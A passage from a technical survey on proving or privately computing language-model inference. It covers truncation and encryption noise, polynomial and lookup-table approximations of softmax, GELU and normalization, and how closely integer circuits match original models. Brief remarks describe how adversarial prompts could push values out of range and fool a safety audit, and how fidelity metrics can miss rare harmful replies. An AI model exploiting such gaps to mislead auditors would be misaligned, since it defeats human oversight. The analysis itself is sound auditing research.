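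Designers reduce the risk by leaving many high-order bits unused, which *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025) lists among the method's drawbacks. Even a small probability of failure matters if a computation rounds often enough. *High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis* (2020) describes a training run with over 7 billion secure multiplications, in which a single failure during a weight update would have replaced a weight with a random number. Part of the remedy was to postpone truncation until it was unavoidable, which left fewer chances to fail.

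Some published accuracy figures do not reflect these failures. Zhou and colleagues found that the code of several systems used a fixed number in place of the random mask, which is insecure but prevents the large error. With the recommended settings, one ten-class image classifier reached 69.63% accuracy using the fixed number but only 12.74% using properly random masks, where guessing would give 10%. Truncating the numbers before multiplying them restored the accuracy to 69.62%.

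More careful protocols avoid the large error by exchanging more messages. Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle (2025), in *SoK: Truncation Untangled*, timed several methods on a 50-layer image classifier with three parties and 32-bit numbers. The fastest, which can still make the large error, took 5.1 seconds. A variant that removes the large error but keeps the off-by-one error took 5.7 seconds, and two exact methods took 11.9 and 22.0 seconds. On a larger image benchmark, every method except the fastest matched the original's accuracy of just over 80% with 32-bit numbers, while the fastest needed 64 bits. The accuracy comparison used only 128 images, so it could not have detected a small loss.

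Researchers disagree about whether the off-by-one error is worth eliminating. *SecONNds* (2025) accepts it to reduce communication, citing earlier evidence that neural networks tolerate it well. *CrypTFlow2* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2020) argues that such errors can accumulate and take the result arbitrarily far from the correct one. Its protocol, for two parties who follow the rules, securely computes the missing corrections, so its output matches that of the plaintext integer network bit for bit.

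*SecONNds* probably has the better argument on average accuracy, but an auditor may also need repeatable results. With random truncation, the same prompt can give slightly different scores on each run, and a different token when two tokens nearly tie. One observed refusal therefore doesn't establish that the model will refuse the same prompt again. Faithful truncation, as in *CrypTFlow2*, makes the result repeatable and lets the auditor reuse anything already established about the plaintext integer network.

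### Noise in homomorphic encryption

CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme often used for neural networks, encodes real numbers at a fixed scale, much like fixed-point arithmetic. Encryption noise mixes with the lowest digits of the message, so decryption returns the message plus a small error. Multiplying and rescaling add further error. Each encryption draws fresh noise, so running the network on two encryptions of the same prompt gives slightly different scores.

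The size of the error depends on the scale and the parameters. In the forum post *Understanding CKKS precision limits for large magnitude values*, a user of the OpenFHE library reports errors of up to about 0.0001 after encrypting and decrypting very large numbers with no computation in between. The numbers had about 15 significant digits, close to the limit of 64-bit floating point, so some of that error may have come from the encoding rather than the noise.

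CKKS cannot in general reproduce an integer network bit for bit. The client can round the final scores after decryption, which removes the noise if it is small enough. But the network also rounds after each layer, and CKKS can only approximate rounding, a step function, with polynomials. Values close to a step may come out wrong or land between two integers.

BFV keeps the noise separate from the message, and decryption removes it completely as long as it stays below a threshold. Sums and products of integers are therefore exact, up to wraparound at the chosen modulus. Requantizing requires division, which BFV can't do efficiently. A designer can either choose a modulus large enough to hold the growing scale, which is practical only for shallow networks, or use another protocol for the rounding. One version of *CrypTFlow2* does the latter. It computes the matrix products under homomorphic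 encryption and has the two parties round the results together, and its output matches the plaintext network in every bit.

TFHE can round numbers without decrypting them, because it applies a lookup table to a number while refreshing its ciphertext. It can therefore reproduce an integer network exactly, except for a small chance that noise leads to the wrong table entry, which engineers make negligible by choosing suitable parameters. But each ciphertext holds only a few bits, so a network with 16-bit activations has to split each number across several ciphertexts and carry digits between them.

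## Approximations of softmax, GELU and normalization

Softmax, GELU and normalization pose a harder problem than rounding, which changes every number in a network slightly, because engineers have to replace the functions themselves, and some replacements barely resemble the originals. They do this mainly for speed. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SecFormer*, ran BERT-base, a 12-layer language model with 110 million parameters, under multiparty computation. Softmax and GELU took 77% of the 71 seconds per input, although they are a small part of the work in ordinary inference. In that setup, a multiplication takes one round of messages and a comparison takes seven. Li and colleagues explain that systems using homomorphic encryption alone have to rework almost every nonlinear layer.

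### Softmax

A circuit that computes softmax the way ordinary software does first subtracts the largest score, m, from every score. This doesn't change the result, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, e^(−m). No score then exceeds 0, so each exponential lies between 0 and 1, and the sum of n exponentials lies between 1 and n. The remaining steps only have to work on those ranges.

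Finding the maximum score, m, requires comparisons, which are awkward under homomorphic encryption. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs whole transformers under homomorphic encryption, and its softmax algorithm does not subtract m from the scores. Suppose 128 scores all equal −10. Softmax gives each a weight of 1/128, whatever their common value. Without the subtraction, the circuit has to divide by a sum of about 0.006, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the error of their division procedure rises rapidly as the divisor approaches zero.

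Proof systems often use a lookup table for the exponential. If the inputs are multiples of 1/256 from −16 to 0, the table has 4,097 entries. For finer inputs, the circuit can split each input x into a coarse part a and a fine part b and use e^(a+b) = eᵃ × eᵇ, so two tables of 256 entries cover 65,536 inputs. Engineers compute the entries in advance and can round each one correctly, as Solberg does in Sable. Below −16 the true value is under 0.0000002, so returning 0 introduces little error.

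Multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption often use a formula instead:

eˣ ≈ (1 + x/2ʳ)^(2ʳ)

The circuit approximates the exponential eˣ in softmax by computing 1 + x/2ʳ and squaring it r times. With r = 6, this gives 0.365 at x = −1, where the exact value is 0.368. Each extra squaring roughly halves the relative error for small x. At x = −8 the result is 42% too low, but the approximate and exact values are both below 0.0004, so the token gets almost no attention with either.

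*CipherPrune* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula with r = 6 and returns 0 for every score below −13. The cutoff is essential because the formula rises again for very negative scores. At x = −192 the base is −2, and raising it to the 64th power gives about 18 quintillion, where the exact value is practically 0. Ordinary transformer code produces such scores when it hides later tokens from earlier ones by adding a huge negative number to their scores. A circuit without the cutoff has to hide those tokens differently, for instance by multiplying their weights by 0.

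The last step divides by the sum. Newton's method finds the reciprocal of x by repeating

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ (2 − x yₖ)

For x = 4 and a starting guess of 0.1, the successive values are 0.16, 0.2176, 0.2458 and 0.2499, close to the exact 0.25. Each step squares the relative error, 1 − xy, so the error shrinks quickly if it starts between −1 and 1 but grows without bound if it starts outside that range. According to Luo and colleagues, CrypTen, a software library for multiparty computation, starts from 3e^(1/2 − x) + 0.003. For large x this is about 0.003, so the method converges only up to about x = 667. If attention were spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, the softmax sum would be 1,000 and the iteration would diverge.

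A related method, Goldschmidt division, multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factors until the denominator reaches 1. In MOAI it takes at least 10 iterations to be accurate enough. The division then uses 11 of the 20 consecutive multiplications in a softmax, which is why some designers want to avoid division.

MPCFormer, an early system from 2022, replaces the exponential with a square:

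weightᵢ = (xᵢ + c)² / ((x₁ + c)² + … + (xₙ + c)²)

The weights still add up to 1, but the parabola rises again for scores below −c. For c = 5 and scores of 2, 0 and −12, softmax gives weights of 0.88, 0.12 and less than 0.000001. The replacement gives 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, so the lowest-scoring token gets as much attention as the highest-scoring one.

*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also removes the division. It takes its replacement from Powerformer, an earlier design, and computes each weight as (x + c)⁵/R, where R is a public constant fixed before deployment. The weights need not add up to 1, and a score below −c gets a negative weight, which softmax never produces. Adding the same amount to every score also changes these weights, though it would leave softmax unchanged.

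### GELU

MPCFormer replaces GELU with the quadratic 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5. GELU is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to x for very positive ones, while the quadratic rises in both directions from a minimum of 0.375. The table compares the quadratic with a more careful approximation, whose coefficients Zhang, Xue and colleagues take from the BumbleBee system.

| x | GELU | MPCFormer's quadratic | Degree-6 polynomial alone | Piecewise approximation |
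|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.000 | 45.5 | 109,736 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.000 | 1.5 | 1.526 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 1.954 | 1.5 | 1.962 | 1.962 |
| 10 | 10.000 | 15.5 | 1,471 | 10 |

The piecewise approximation of GELU returns 0 for x up to −5, uses a cubic from −5 to −1.97 and a degree-6 polynomial from −1.97 to 3, and returns x above 3. GELU approaches 0 for very negative inputs and x for large positive ones, so the approximation stays accurate at both extremes. The pieces do not quite meet at 3, where the output drops from 3.016 to 3.000.

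PUMA (2023) also approximates GELU piecewise, using polynomials near zero, 0 below that range and x above it. BOLT (2024) uses a single degree-4 polynomial between −2.7 and 2.7, with 0 below and x above. Luo and colleagues instead approximate the error function inside GELU, using a sum of seven sine waves near zero and constants on either side. When they compared GELU protocols on inputs from −10 to 10, the average error was 0.002 for PUMA and 0.003 for their own.

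CrypTen's version was far worse. It uses a Taylor polynomial, which matches a function and its derivatives at one point but can be inaccurate away from it. The average error was 0.001 for inputs between −1 and 1, about 30,000 between −5 and 5, and 7.5 million between −10 and 10.

To evaluate a piecewise function, the circuit must also determine which piece applies. Multiparty computation can do this exactly with comparisons. Homomorphic encryption can only approximate a comparison, so a selector, which should be 1 for the piece that applies and 0 for the others, may come out as 0.001 instead of 0. NEXUS, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe as the first system to run transformers under homomorphic encryption without interaction, multiplies each piece by its selector and adds the products. With the degree-6 polynomial in the table, a selector of 0.001 at x = −20 would add about 110 to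 an output that should be 0.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues raise this objection against NEXUS, adding that NEXUS supports inputs from −8 to 8, while they observed inputs from −20 to 10 in BERT-base. They are criticizing a competitor, but the arithmetic supports their objection because a small selector error is harmless only if the inactive polynomial also stays small.

### Why wide intervals need high degrees

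MOAI uses one polynomial for the whole interval, so it does not need to select pieces. A common formula for GELU contains tanh, which MOAI approximates with a polynomial of degree 23 on the interval from −20 to 10.

That polynomial is a minimax approximation, meaning it has the smallest maximum error on the interval of any polynomial of its degree. The Remez algorithm finds it by adjusting the coefficients until the error reaches the same size, with alternating signs, at n + 2 or more points for a polynomial of degree n. Unlike a Taylor polynomial, a minimax polynomial spreads the error over the whole interval.

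The polynomial degree required grows with the width of the interval. Over a wide interval, GELU is close to (x + |x|)/2, so the hard part is approximating |x|. Between −R and R, the best quadratic approximation of |x| is x²/R + R/8. Its largest error is R/8, too high at 0 and ±R and too low at ±R/2. Doubling the width of the interval doubles this error, while doubling the degree only about halves it, so the degree must grow roughly in proportion to R to keep the error fixed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite the same rule for tanh.

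For GELU itself, the error is half as large, so the best quadratic stays within about 0.6 of GELU on the interval from −10 to 10. Even that would be a poor substitute, but MPCFormer's quadratic is much less accurate, with an error of 5.5 at x = 10.

A flat function like tanh permits a shortcut, which MOAI can use for models with larger inputs. Suppose a polynomial approximates tanh between −10 and 10. The cubic

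B(x) = x − 4x³/2,700

maps the interval from −15 to 15 onto the one from −10 to 10 and barely changes small inputs. At x = 15 it returns 10, which is harmless because tanh is practically 1 at both points. Applying further cubics extends the interval again, at the cost of a few multiplications each. Beyond the extended interval the trick fails badly. At x = 30 the cubic returns −10, so the circuit computes a tanh of −1 where the correct value is 1.

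### Normalization

LayerNorm and RMSNorm need an inverse square root, which is hard to approximate because its input can span a wide range. Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues (2023), in *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption*, found variances from 1 to 1 billion in their trained language models. If a table covered that range with 65,536 evenly spaced entries, the entries would be about 15,000 apart. All variances from 1 to 15,000 would share one entry, although the inverse square root falls from 1 to 0.008 over that interval. In large models, the normalization table can become the main limit on accuracy.

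A circuit can shrink the range by factoring out a power of 4. For instance, 50 = 4² × 3.125, so 1/√50 = 1/4 × 1/√3.125. The table then only covers inputs from 1 to 4. In a proof, the prover can supply the exponent and show that the remaining factor lies in this range. Under homomorphic encryption, finding the exponent would again require comparisons.

Newton's method works here as well. To approximate 1/√x, the circuit repeats

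yₖ₊₁ = yₖ (3 − x yₖ²)/2

Luo and colleagues use an equivalent Goldschmidt iteration. They first divide the sum of squared deviations by a constant, 2,000, which should bring it between 0.001 and 2.99, and then run 11 steps from a starting value of 1. The iteration fails in different ways outside that interval:

- For x = 4, it settles on −0.5 where the correct value is 0.5, which would flip the sign of every entry in the normalized vector.
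- For x = 6, the values run 1, −1.5, 7.9, −1,453 and keep growing.
- For x = 0.00001, it stops at about 85 after 11 steps, far short of the correct 316.

Mathematically equivalent formulas can require different input ranges. NEXUS avoids an early division by the vector's length d by computing d·xⱼ minus the sum of the entries. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that the input to the inverse square root is then d³ times the variance. For BERT-base, where d = 768, this factor is about 450 million and puts the input outside the supported range. MOAI divides by d² or d³ before taking the root.

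Some designers change the model instead. Zimerman and colleagues first tried batch normalization, whose constants are fixed after training, but their language models failed to converge. They then kept LayerNorm and added a training penalty on the largest variance in each layer. In one experiment this cut the largest variance from 3,300 to 300, and a similar penalty cut the largest inputs to the activation functions from 70 to 20. These ranges are narrow enough for low-degree polynomials to approximate the functions adequately.

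EncFormer subtracts the mean as LayerNorm does, but multiplies by a fixed scale instead of dividing by the standard deviation. Doubling every entry of a vector leaves LayerNorm's output almost unchanged, but makes EncFormer's output entries deviate twice as far from their usual offset. This step therefore no longer corrects unusually large vectors.

### What happens outside the interval

A polynomial approximation still returns a value outside its interval, but that value can be arbitrarily wrong. The degree-6 polynomial for GELU is accurate up to x = 3 but returns 1,471 at x = 10. Later layers then receive inputs far outside their own intervals, so a single out-of-range value can ruin the whole computation. As with wraparound, neither multiparty computation nor homomorphic encryption reports the error.

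The effect of an out-of-range input on a lookup table depends on whether the circuit clips the input first. If it does, every input beyond the table's edge gets the last entry. This is harmless for the exponential at −20 but wrong for GELU at 20 if the table ends at 8, because the result is about 8 instead of about 20. If the circuit does not clip, the function is undefined beyond the edge and an honest prover cannot produce a proof. The safest choice for GELU is a piecewise function that returns 0 for large negative inputs and x for large positive ones, because these remain good approximations however large the input becomes.

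Engineers usually choose an interval the way they choose a static scale, by recording the extremes on sample text. Suppose they record the largest value at one point in the network for each of 1,000 passages. For a new passage from the same source, the chance that its largest value exceeds all of the recorded ones is at most 1 in 1,001. A network has many such points, so the chance that a value falls outside at least one interval is higher, but it can still be small for ordinary text.

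That bound does not apply to text from another source. An unfamiliar language, a very long document or a string of random symbols may produce values that no sample passage did. Adversarial prompts are more worrying, because an attacker who knows the intervals could search for text that pushes a value outside them. If the original model would respond to a prompt with harmful instructions but the circuit function returns gibberish, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the original model is safe.

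Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that transformers contain a few very large activations that are critical to their performance. A circuit has to represent these activations accurately, so clipping every extreme value does not work in general.

There is little direct evidence on how often such failures occur. Zimerman and colleagues leave adversarial attacks and inputs unlike the training data to future work. The accuracy tests of MOAI and EncFormer use GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks with few inputs designed to break a model's arithmetic.

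### Close approximations and retrained replacements

PUMA, NEXUS and MOAI keep the original network's weights and are designed to reproduce its functions closely. Better polynomials or more iterations bring the approximation closer to the original function on the chosen interval. MPCFormer, Powerformer and EncFormer replace the original functions with ones of a different shape, then retrain the network to work with them. The usual method is distillation, in which a new network, the student, is trained to reproduce the outputs and internal values of the old one, the teacher.

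Distillation can restore a benchmark score without restoring the original function. The student learns to imitate the teacher only on the training examples, so it may behave differently on other inputs.

Luo and colleagues' early comparison on small models shows how much the choice of replacement matters. Each figure is an average score out of 100 over five language tasks.

| System and model | Original | Replaced and fine-tuned | Replaced and distilled |
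|---|---|---|---|
| MPCFormer, BERT-base | 79.7 | 48.0 | 75.4 |
| SecFormer, BERT-base | 79.7 | 75.9 | 78.8 |
| MPCFormer, BERT-large | 82.1 | 36.7 | 56.1 |
| SecFormer, BERT-large | 82.1 | 79.6 | 80.8 |

SecFormer and MPCFormer both use the quadratic replacement for softmax, but SecFormer keeps an accurate GELU, so most of MPCFormer's performance loss comes from its quadratic GELU. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment, MPCFormer's version of BERT-large scored 0 even after distillation, compared with 61.7 for the original. The comparison for BERT-large is somewhat unfair, because MPCFormer originally used a different softmax replacement for that model to preserve its performance.

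The same study lists PUMA's scores as identical to the original's on all five tasks for both models. PUMA's approximations are close enough to make that plausible, but such exact agreement may mean that the figures are simply the original's scores rather than results from a separate test.

Zimerman and colleagues' early work on polynomial transformers makes it easier to separate approximation error from the effect of changing the architecture and training. They replaced softmax with a simpler function that acts on each score separately, trained the networks from scratch, narrowed the input ranges by further training, and then substituted polynomials. For a 12-layer language model, perplexity rose from 16.89 for an ordinary transformer to 17.15 after the changes to the architecture and training, and to 18.91 after the substitution. For a 6-layer model, the figures were 18.98, 19.15 and 19.89.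 The substitution leaves the weights unchanged, so the increase it caused is approximation error in the strict sense. This error accounted for most of the total increase in both models and was more than twice as large in the deeper one. That is consistent with errors accumulating across layers, though two models are weak evidence.

Accuracy fell less on image classification, from 73.4% to 70.8% on one benchmark and from 59.4% to 58.9% on another. Most of the loss came from the new architecture.

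The systems from 2025 and 2026 lose less accuracy, but most of the tests still use BERT models. In Zhang, Xue and colleagues' comparison, BOLT's polynomials scored within 0.3 points of IRON, an earlier system that uses lookup tables, on three sizes of BERT. Their own system, CipherPrune, discards tokens that receive little attention and uses cruder polynomials for the less important of those that remain, so the quality of the approximation depends on the prompt. On four tasks, its accuracy ranged from 0.4 points below to 0.9 points above that of BOLT without pruning. These results are averages over ordinary sentences, so CipherPrune could still discard a token that matters in an unusual one.

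EncFormer compares three versions of BERT-base: the original, one retrained with the replacement functions, and the encrypted version. Their accuracies were 92.4%, 92.1% and 91.8% on a sentiment task, and 72.6%, 69.4% and 70.0% on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Zhu and colleagues conclude that encryption reduces accuracy only slightly and that the replacements cause the rest of the loss. The retrained and encrypted versions differ by about three of 872 examples on the sentiment task and two of 277 on RTE, so the test sets are too small to measure the effect of encryption or of the replacements precisely.

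MOAI uses a fine-tuned BERT-base without retraining it for encryption, and its accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on three tasks. The larger Llama-3-8B lost 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also counted how many of BERT-base's individual answers changed, a figure that most of these studies omit. On RTE, the encrypted and unencrypted versions gave different answers to 42 of 3,001 questions (1.4%), but most of the changes cancelled out, so the score fell only from 65.7% to 65.5%.

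## How the difference is measured and how large it is

Yoon and colleagues define the fidelity error as an average discrepancy. Its value depends on the texts included and on how researchers measure the discrepancy. The choice of text matters even between similar sources. According to Solberg, FlashProve's disagreement rates of 6.8% and 9.4% both come from encyclopedia text.

Researchers estimate the error from a sample because they cannot average over every possible prompt. Solberg compared an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the BF16 original at 296,815 positions of encyclopedia text. The perplexity of either model alone was uncertain by about 6%, mostly because some passages are harder to predict than others. Solberg tested both models on the same passages, so most of this uncertainty cancels in the comparison. The integer model's perplexity was 8.3% higher, with a 95% interval from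 7.3% to 9.5%.

### What each measure can miss

The most direct measure is the numerical difference between the two models' layer outputs or final scores, relative to the original values. This helps locate a faulty step, but it predicts the model's behavior poorly. Adding 5 to every token's score is a large numerical error that leaves the token probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. However, an error of 0.1 in a single score can change the reply if the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied.

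The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that the models assign to the next token:

KL = Σ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t))

Here P(t) is the original model's probability for token t, Q(t) is the circuit function's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Each token is weighted by its probability in the original model, so rare tokens contribute little. Suppose the original model starts a harmful reply with probability 1 in 1,000 and the circuit function with probability 1 in 10,000. If there is only one alternative, the KL divergence is 0.0014, lower than any average Yoon and colleagues measured for an integer model. But an auditor would need ten times as many samples to find the harmful reply.

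Greedy agreement is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first, given the same preceding text. It does not measure how much probability each model gives that token. If the probabilities of two tokens change from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the models disagree, although the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If the probabilities change from 95% and 5% to 55% and 45%, the models agree, although the divergence is about 500 times as large. At a positive temperature, the second change would affect far more replies.

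Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln P(t₁) + … + ln P(tₙ)) / n)

P(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An 8.3% increase in perplexity means the model's log probability for that token fell by 0.08 on average. Perplexity measures how well each model predicts the text, not how closely the two models agree, so improvements at some positions can offset losses at others. One of Solberg's comparison models, an 8-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a perplexity 0.4% lower than the original's, yet it chose a different top token at 4.5% of positions.

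Task accuracy is the measure closest to what users care about, but it also hides differences that cancel out. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Solberg's integer version of Qwen3-32B scored 1.7 percentage points below the original. Of the 1,319 problems, 54 were solved only by the original and 31 only by the integer model, so the two differed on 85 problems, or 6.4%, nearly four times the change in the score. This count omits problems that both models got wrong in different ways.

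The right measure depends on what the auditor wants to establish. Yoon and colleagues built a proof that tests whether a text was probably in a model's training data, using the average log probability of the text's least likely tokens. For each model, they took the fifth of positions where the actual next token had the lowest probability, and measured how much the two sets overlapped rather than greedy agreement, which would be nearly useless for checking such a proof.

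### Nine models in simulated integer arithmetic

Yoon and colleagues applied these measures to nine models: three sizes of GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks.

The measurements come from simulating the integer arithmetic in ordinary software, because writing a fast integer program for every combination of model and number format would have taken too long. The simulation rounds each weight and activation to the nearest value the integer format can represent, converts it back to floating point, and continues with floating-point operations. Lookup tables replace GELU or SiLU, the inverse square root in normalization, and the exponential and reciprocal in softmax.

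The simulation keeps some operations in floating point. It does not round the attention scores after multiplying queries and keys, or the weighted averages of the values. It also uses floating point to encode token positions, mask later tokens, compute the sums inside normalization and softmax, and select experts in the router. A real circuit needs an integer version of each operation, so it could lose more accuracy than the simulation shows.

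The simulation also adds its own rounding. In the matrix-product test on GPT-2 Small, running the simulation in BF16 added more error than rounding the inputs to 16-bit integers did. Yoon and colleagues load their models in BF16. If the main experiments also computed in that format, the small differences they report for 16-bit integers may come mostly from BF16 rounding.

One test reduced the precision of either the weights or the activations and kept the other at 16 bits. With 8-bit weights, perplexity stayed below about 1.2 times the original. With 8-bit activations, it rose more than tenfold in most models, and most needed at least 12- or 14-bit activations to come close to the original. This is probably because activations have outliers and static scales. Sensitivity did not increase steadily with model size.

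8-bit activations can still be usable in a circuit. Solberg's matrix products take 8-bit inputs, and perplexity rose by only 8.3%. That design rotates the activations to spread out the outliers and gives each token its own scale, so how a circuit chooses its scales can matter as much as the number of bits.

### The normalization table

Rounding weights and activations to 16 bits had little effect on its own. Yoon and colleagues then replaced the nonlinear functions with lookup tables of 2¹² or 2¹⁶ evenly spaced entries. The figures below are the perplexity on encyclopedia text divided by the perplexity without lookup tables. They also tested four models with 2²⁴ entries in the main normalization tables and 2¹⁶ in the rest, and the last column gives those results.

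| Model | 2¹² entries | 2¹⁶ entries | 2²⁴ for normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.011 | 1.000 | |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.002 | 1.001 | |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.002 | 1.000 | |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,356 | 3.07 | |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 126 | 1.000 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,255 | 1,497 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,248 | 1,127 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | over 10,000 | 32.5 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 148 | 131 | 1.001 |

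Tables with 2¹² entries were enough for GPT-2 but made every newer model useless, and even 2¹⁶ entries ruined four of the five largest. Testing only GPT-2 would therefore have led a designer to choose tables that were too small for the newer models.

To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues replaced one function at a time with a table and left the others exact. In Llama-3.1-8B and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the inverse square root in RMSNorm caused nearly all of the loss. At one place in the 7-billion-parameter model, the inputs to that function ranged from 0 to about 65,461 on the calibration text. A table with 65,536 entries has a spacing of almost exactly 1 over that range, and 66% of the inputs rounded to the entry at zero. The inverse square root changes fastest near zero. It is 2 for an input of 0.25 and 10 for 0.01, but the table returned the same value for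 both. With 2²⁴ entries, the spacing fell to 0.0039, and none of the sampled inputs rounded to zero.

Qwen3-30B-A3B failed differently. This model also normalizes its queries and keys, which requires a further set of inverse square roots. Using tables only for the main normalization raised perplexity by 4%, and using them only for the queries and keys raised it by 0.1%. With all the tables in place, perplexity rose 131-fold. Making only the main normalization exact reduced the increase to 0.3%, and making only the query and key normalization exact reduced it to 4%. Restoring any other function hardly helped. The damage came from combining two approximations that were nearly harmless separately, so testing each component on its own can miss a serious failure.

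The repair is practical because it enlarges only one kind of table. A table with 2²⁴ entries occupies 64 megabytes, compared with 256 kilobytes for one with 2¹⁶. When Yoon and colleagues enlarged the GELU and exponential tables of GPT-2 Small from 2¹⁶ to 2²⁴ entries, proving took 2.6 times as long. Shrinking those tables to 2⁸ entries barely reduced proving time, and neither did reducing weights or activations from 16 to 8 bits. A designer therefore gains little from very low precision, provided the numbers fit in the field.

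That condition matters for 16-bit arithmetic because a sum of just a few products can exceed a 31-bit prime. Yoon and colleagues did not have enough memory to generate complete proofs for their largest models, so their accuracy results for those models come from simulated circuits that they did not prove.

After the repair, 16-bit versions of the five largest models stayed close to their originals. On average, 93.6% to 97.0% of the five top-ranked tokens were the same, and the KL divergence was 0.003 to 0.015. The selections of least likely positions, which matter for the training-data test, overlapped by 97.0% to 98.5%. Solberg's agreement figures count only the top token, so they are not comparable with the top-five figures here.

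With 12-bit weights and activations and the same tables, the overlap among the top five fell to between 60.5% and 90.4%, and the KL divergence rose to between 0.03 and 0.76. Llama-3.1-8B did worst on every measure and also lost the most accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Each result comes from a single run over 8,192 positions, so small differences mean little. For instance, on web text, the version of Qwen2.5-7B with tables appeared closer to the original than the version with exact nonlinear functions.

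### Three models in exact integer arithmetic

Solberg measured the integer function that Sable proves, not a simulation of it. The test program produced the same scores and top tokens as the program that prepares the proof. For comparison, Solberg also tested two ordinary 8-bit compressions, FP8 and an integer scheme called SmoothQuant, both simulated in BF16. The tests used encyclopedia text, all 14,042 questions of MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), and GSM8K.

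| Model | Version | Perplexity relative to BF16 | Greedy agreement | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | BF16 | | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | +0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | SmoothQuant | +1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| | Circuit function | +8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | BF16 | | | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | +0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | SmoothQuant | +1.7% | 92.4% | 81.8% | 94.2% |
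| | Circuit function | +6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BF16 | | | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| | FP8 | +0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | SmoothQuant | −0.4% | 95.5% | 79.5% | 92.1% |
| | Circuit function | +1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

For all three models, the circuit function was the least faithful version on every measure. The loss of 1.4 to 1.6 points on MMLU is small but too consistent to be due to chance. The loss of 0.6 points on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-32B is about eight problems and could be due to chance.

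Perplexity and greedy agreement rank the three conversions differently. The integer version of Qwen3-32B is closer to its original than that of Qwen2.5-32B by perplexity, but further away by greedy agreement. Agreement can also fall substantially with little loss of accuracy. On the encyclopedia text, the original Qwen2.5-32B's top token matched the actual next word at 62.0% of positions and the integer model's at 60.4%, even though the two models chose different tokens at 13.7% of positions. In most of those cases, either both tokens were wrong or a new error was offset by a correction elsewhere.

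Anthropic's figures for FlashProve correspond to greedy agreement of 93.2% and 90.6%, higher than for any of Solberg's three circuit functions. The comparison is loose because the models differ greatly. FlashProve's test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). According to Solberg, Anthropic ran no task benchmark, so how much the disagreements affect the model's answers is unknown.

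### Which steps cause the loss

Solberg looked for the source of the error by increasing the precision of one step of the circuit function at a time. For Qwen2.5-32B, storing queries and keys with 12 bits instead of 8 removed 37% of the perplexity gap and raised greedy agreement to 88.6%. A floating-point softmax, a finer SiLU and a more precise intermediate product in the feed-forward network each removed less than about 3%. Calibrating on encyclopedia text instead of technical text made no difference. The remaining 63% of the gap comes from steps that Solberg did not vary, probably including the 8-bit inputs to the large matrix products.

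Queries and keys are sensitive to error because softmax exponentiates their product. An error of 0.5 in an attention score multiplies that token's unnormalized weight by e^0.5, or about 1.65, however accurately the circuit computes the exponential. A floating-point softmax could therefore fail to help, since it received the same inaccurate scores.

The two Qwen3 models had different weak points, even though Solberg converted them by much the same method:

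- In Qwen3-32B, the main problem was the input to the last matrix product of the feed-forward network. Leaving it unrounded removed 57% of the gap, and using 9 bits instead of 8 removed 46%. More precise queries and keys removed only 21%.
- In Qwen3-30B-A3B, more precise queries and keys removed 145% of the gap. A floating-point router made no measurable difference, so wrongly chosen experts do not explain the loss.

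A figure above 100% means that the modified circuit function had lower perplexity than the original model. It predicted the text better, which is also a difference from the original. Making every step more precise at once removed only 45% of the same model's gap, so the effects of individual steps are not additive. Solberg ran these tests on only 24 passages, and this model's gap was just 2%, so its percentages are especially uncertain.

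Most of these improvements would make the proof slower. Solberg estimates that 12-bit queries and keys would increase the proving time for Qwen2.5-32B by 30% for texts of 4,096 tokens and by 68% for 16,384 tokens. One improvement added no proving time. When a circuit multiplies queries by keys, it can give more of the available precision to one or the other, and the best split varies between parts of the model. Choosing the split separately for each part removed 23% of the perplexity gap in Qwen3-32B and 53% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. It also raised their MMLU scores by 2.6 and 3.0 points, and these gains are larger than the remaining losses.

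Perplexity can also be a misleading guide to which improvements to adopt. In an earlier calibration of Qwen3-32B, the 9-bit input improved perplexity and MMLU but lowered the GSM8K score. Solberg left it out because it was unclear whether the drop reflected worse reasoning or a change in answer style.

### Why equal errors change different numbers of answers

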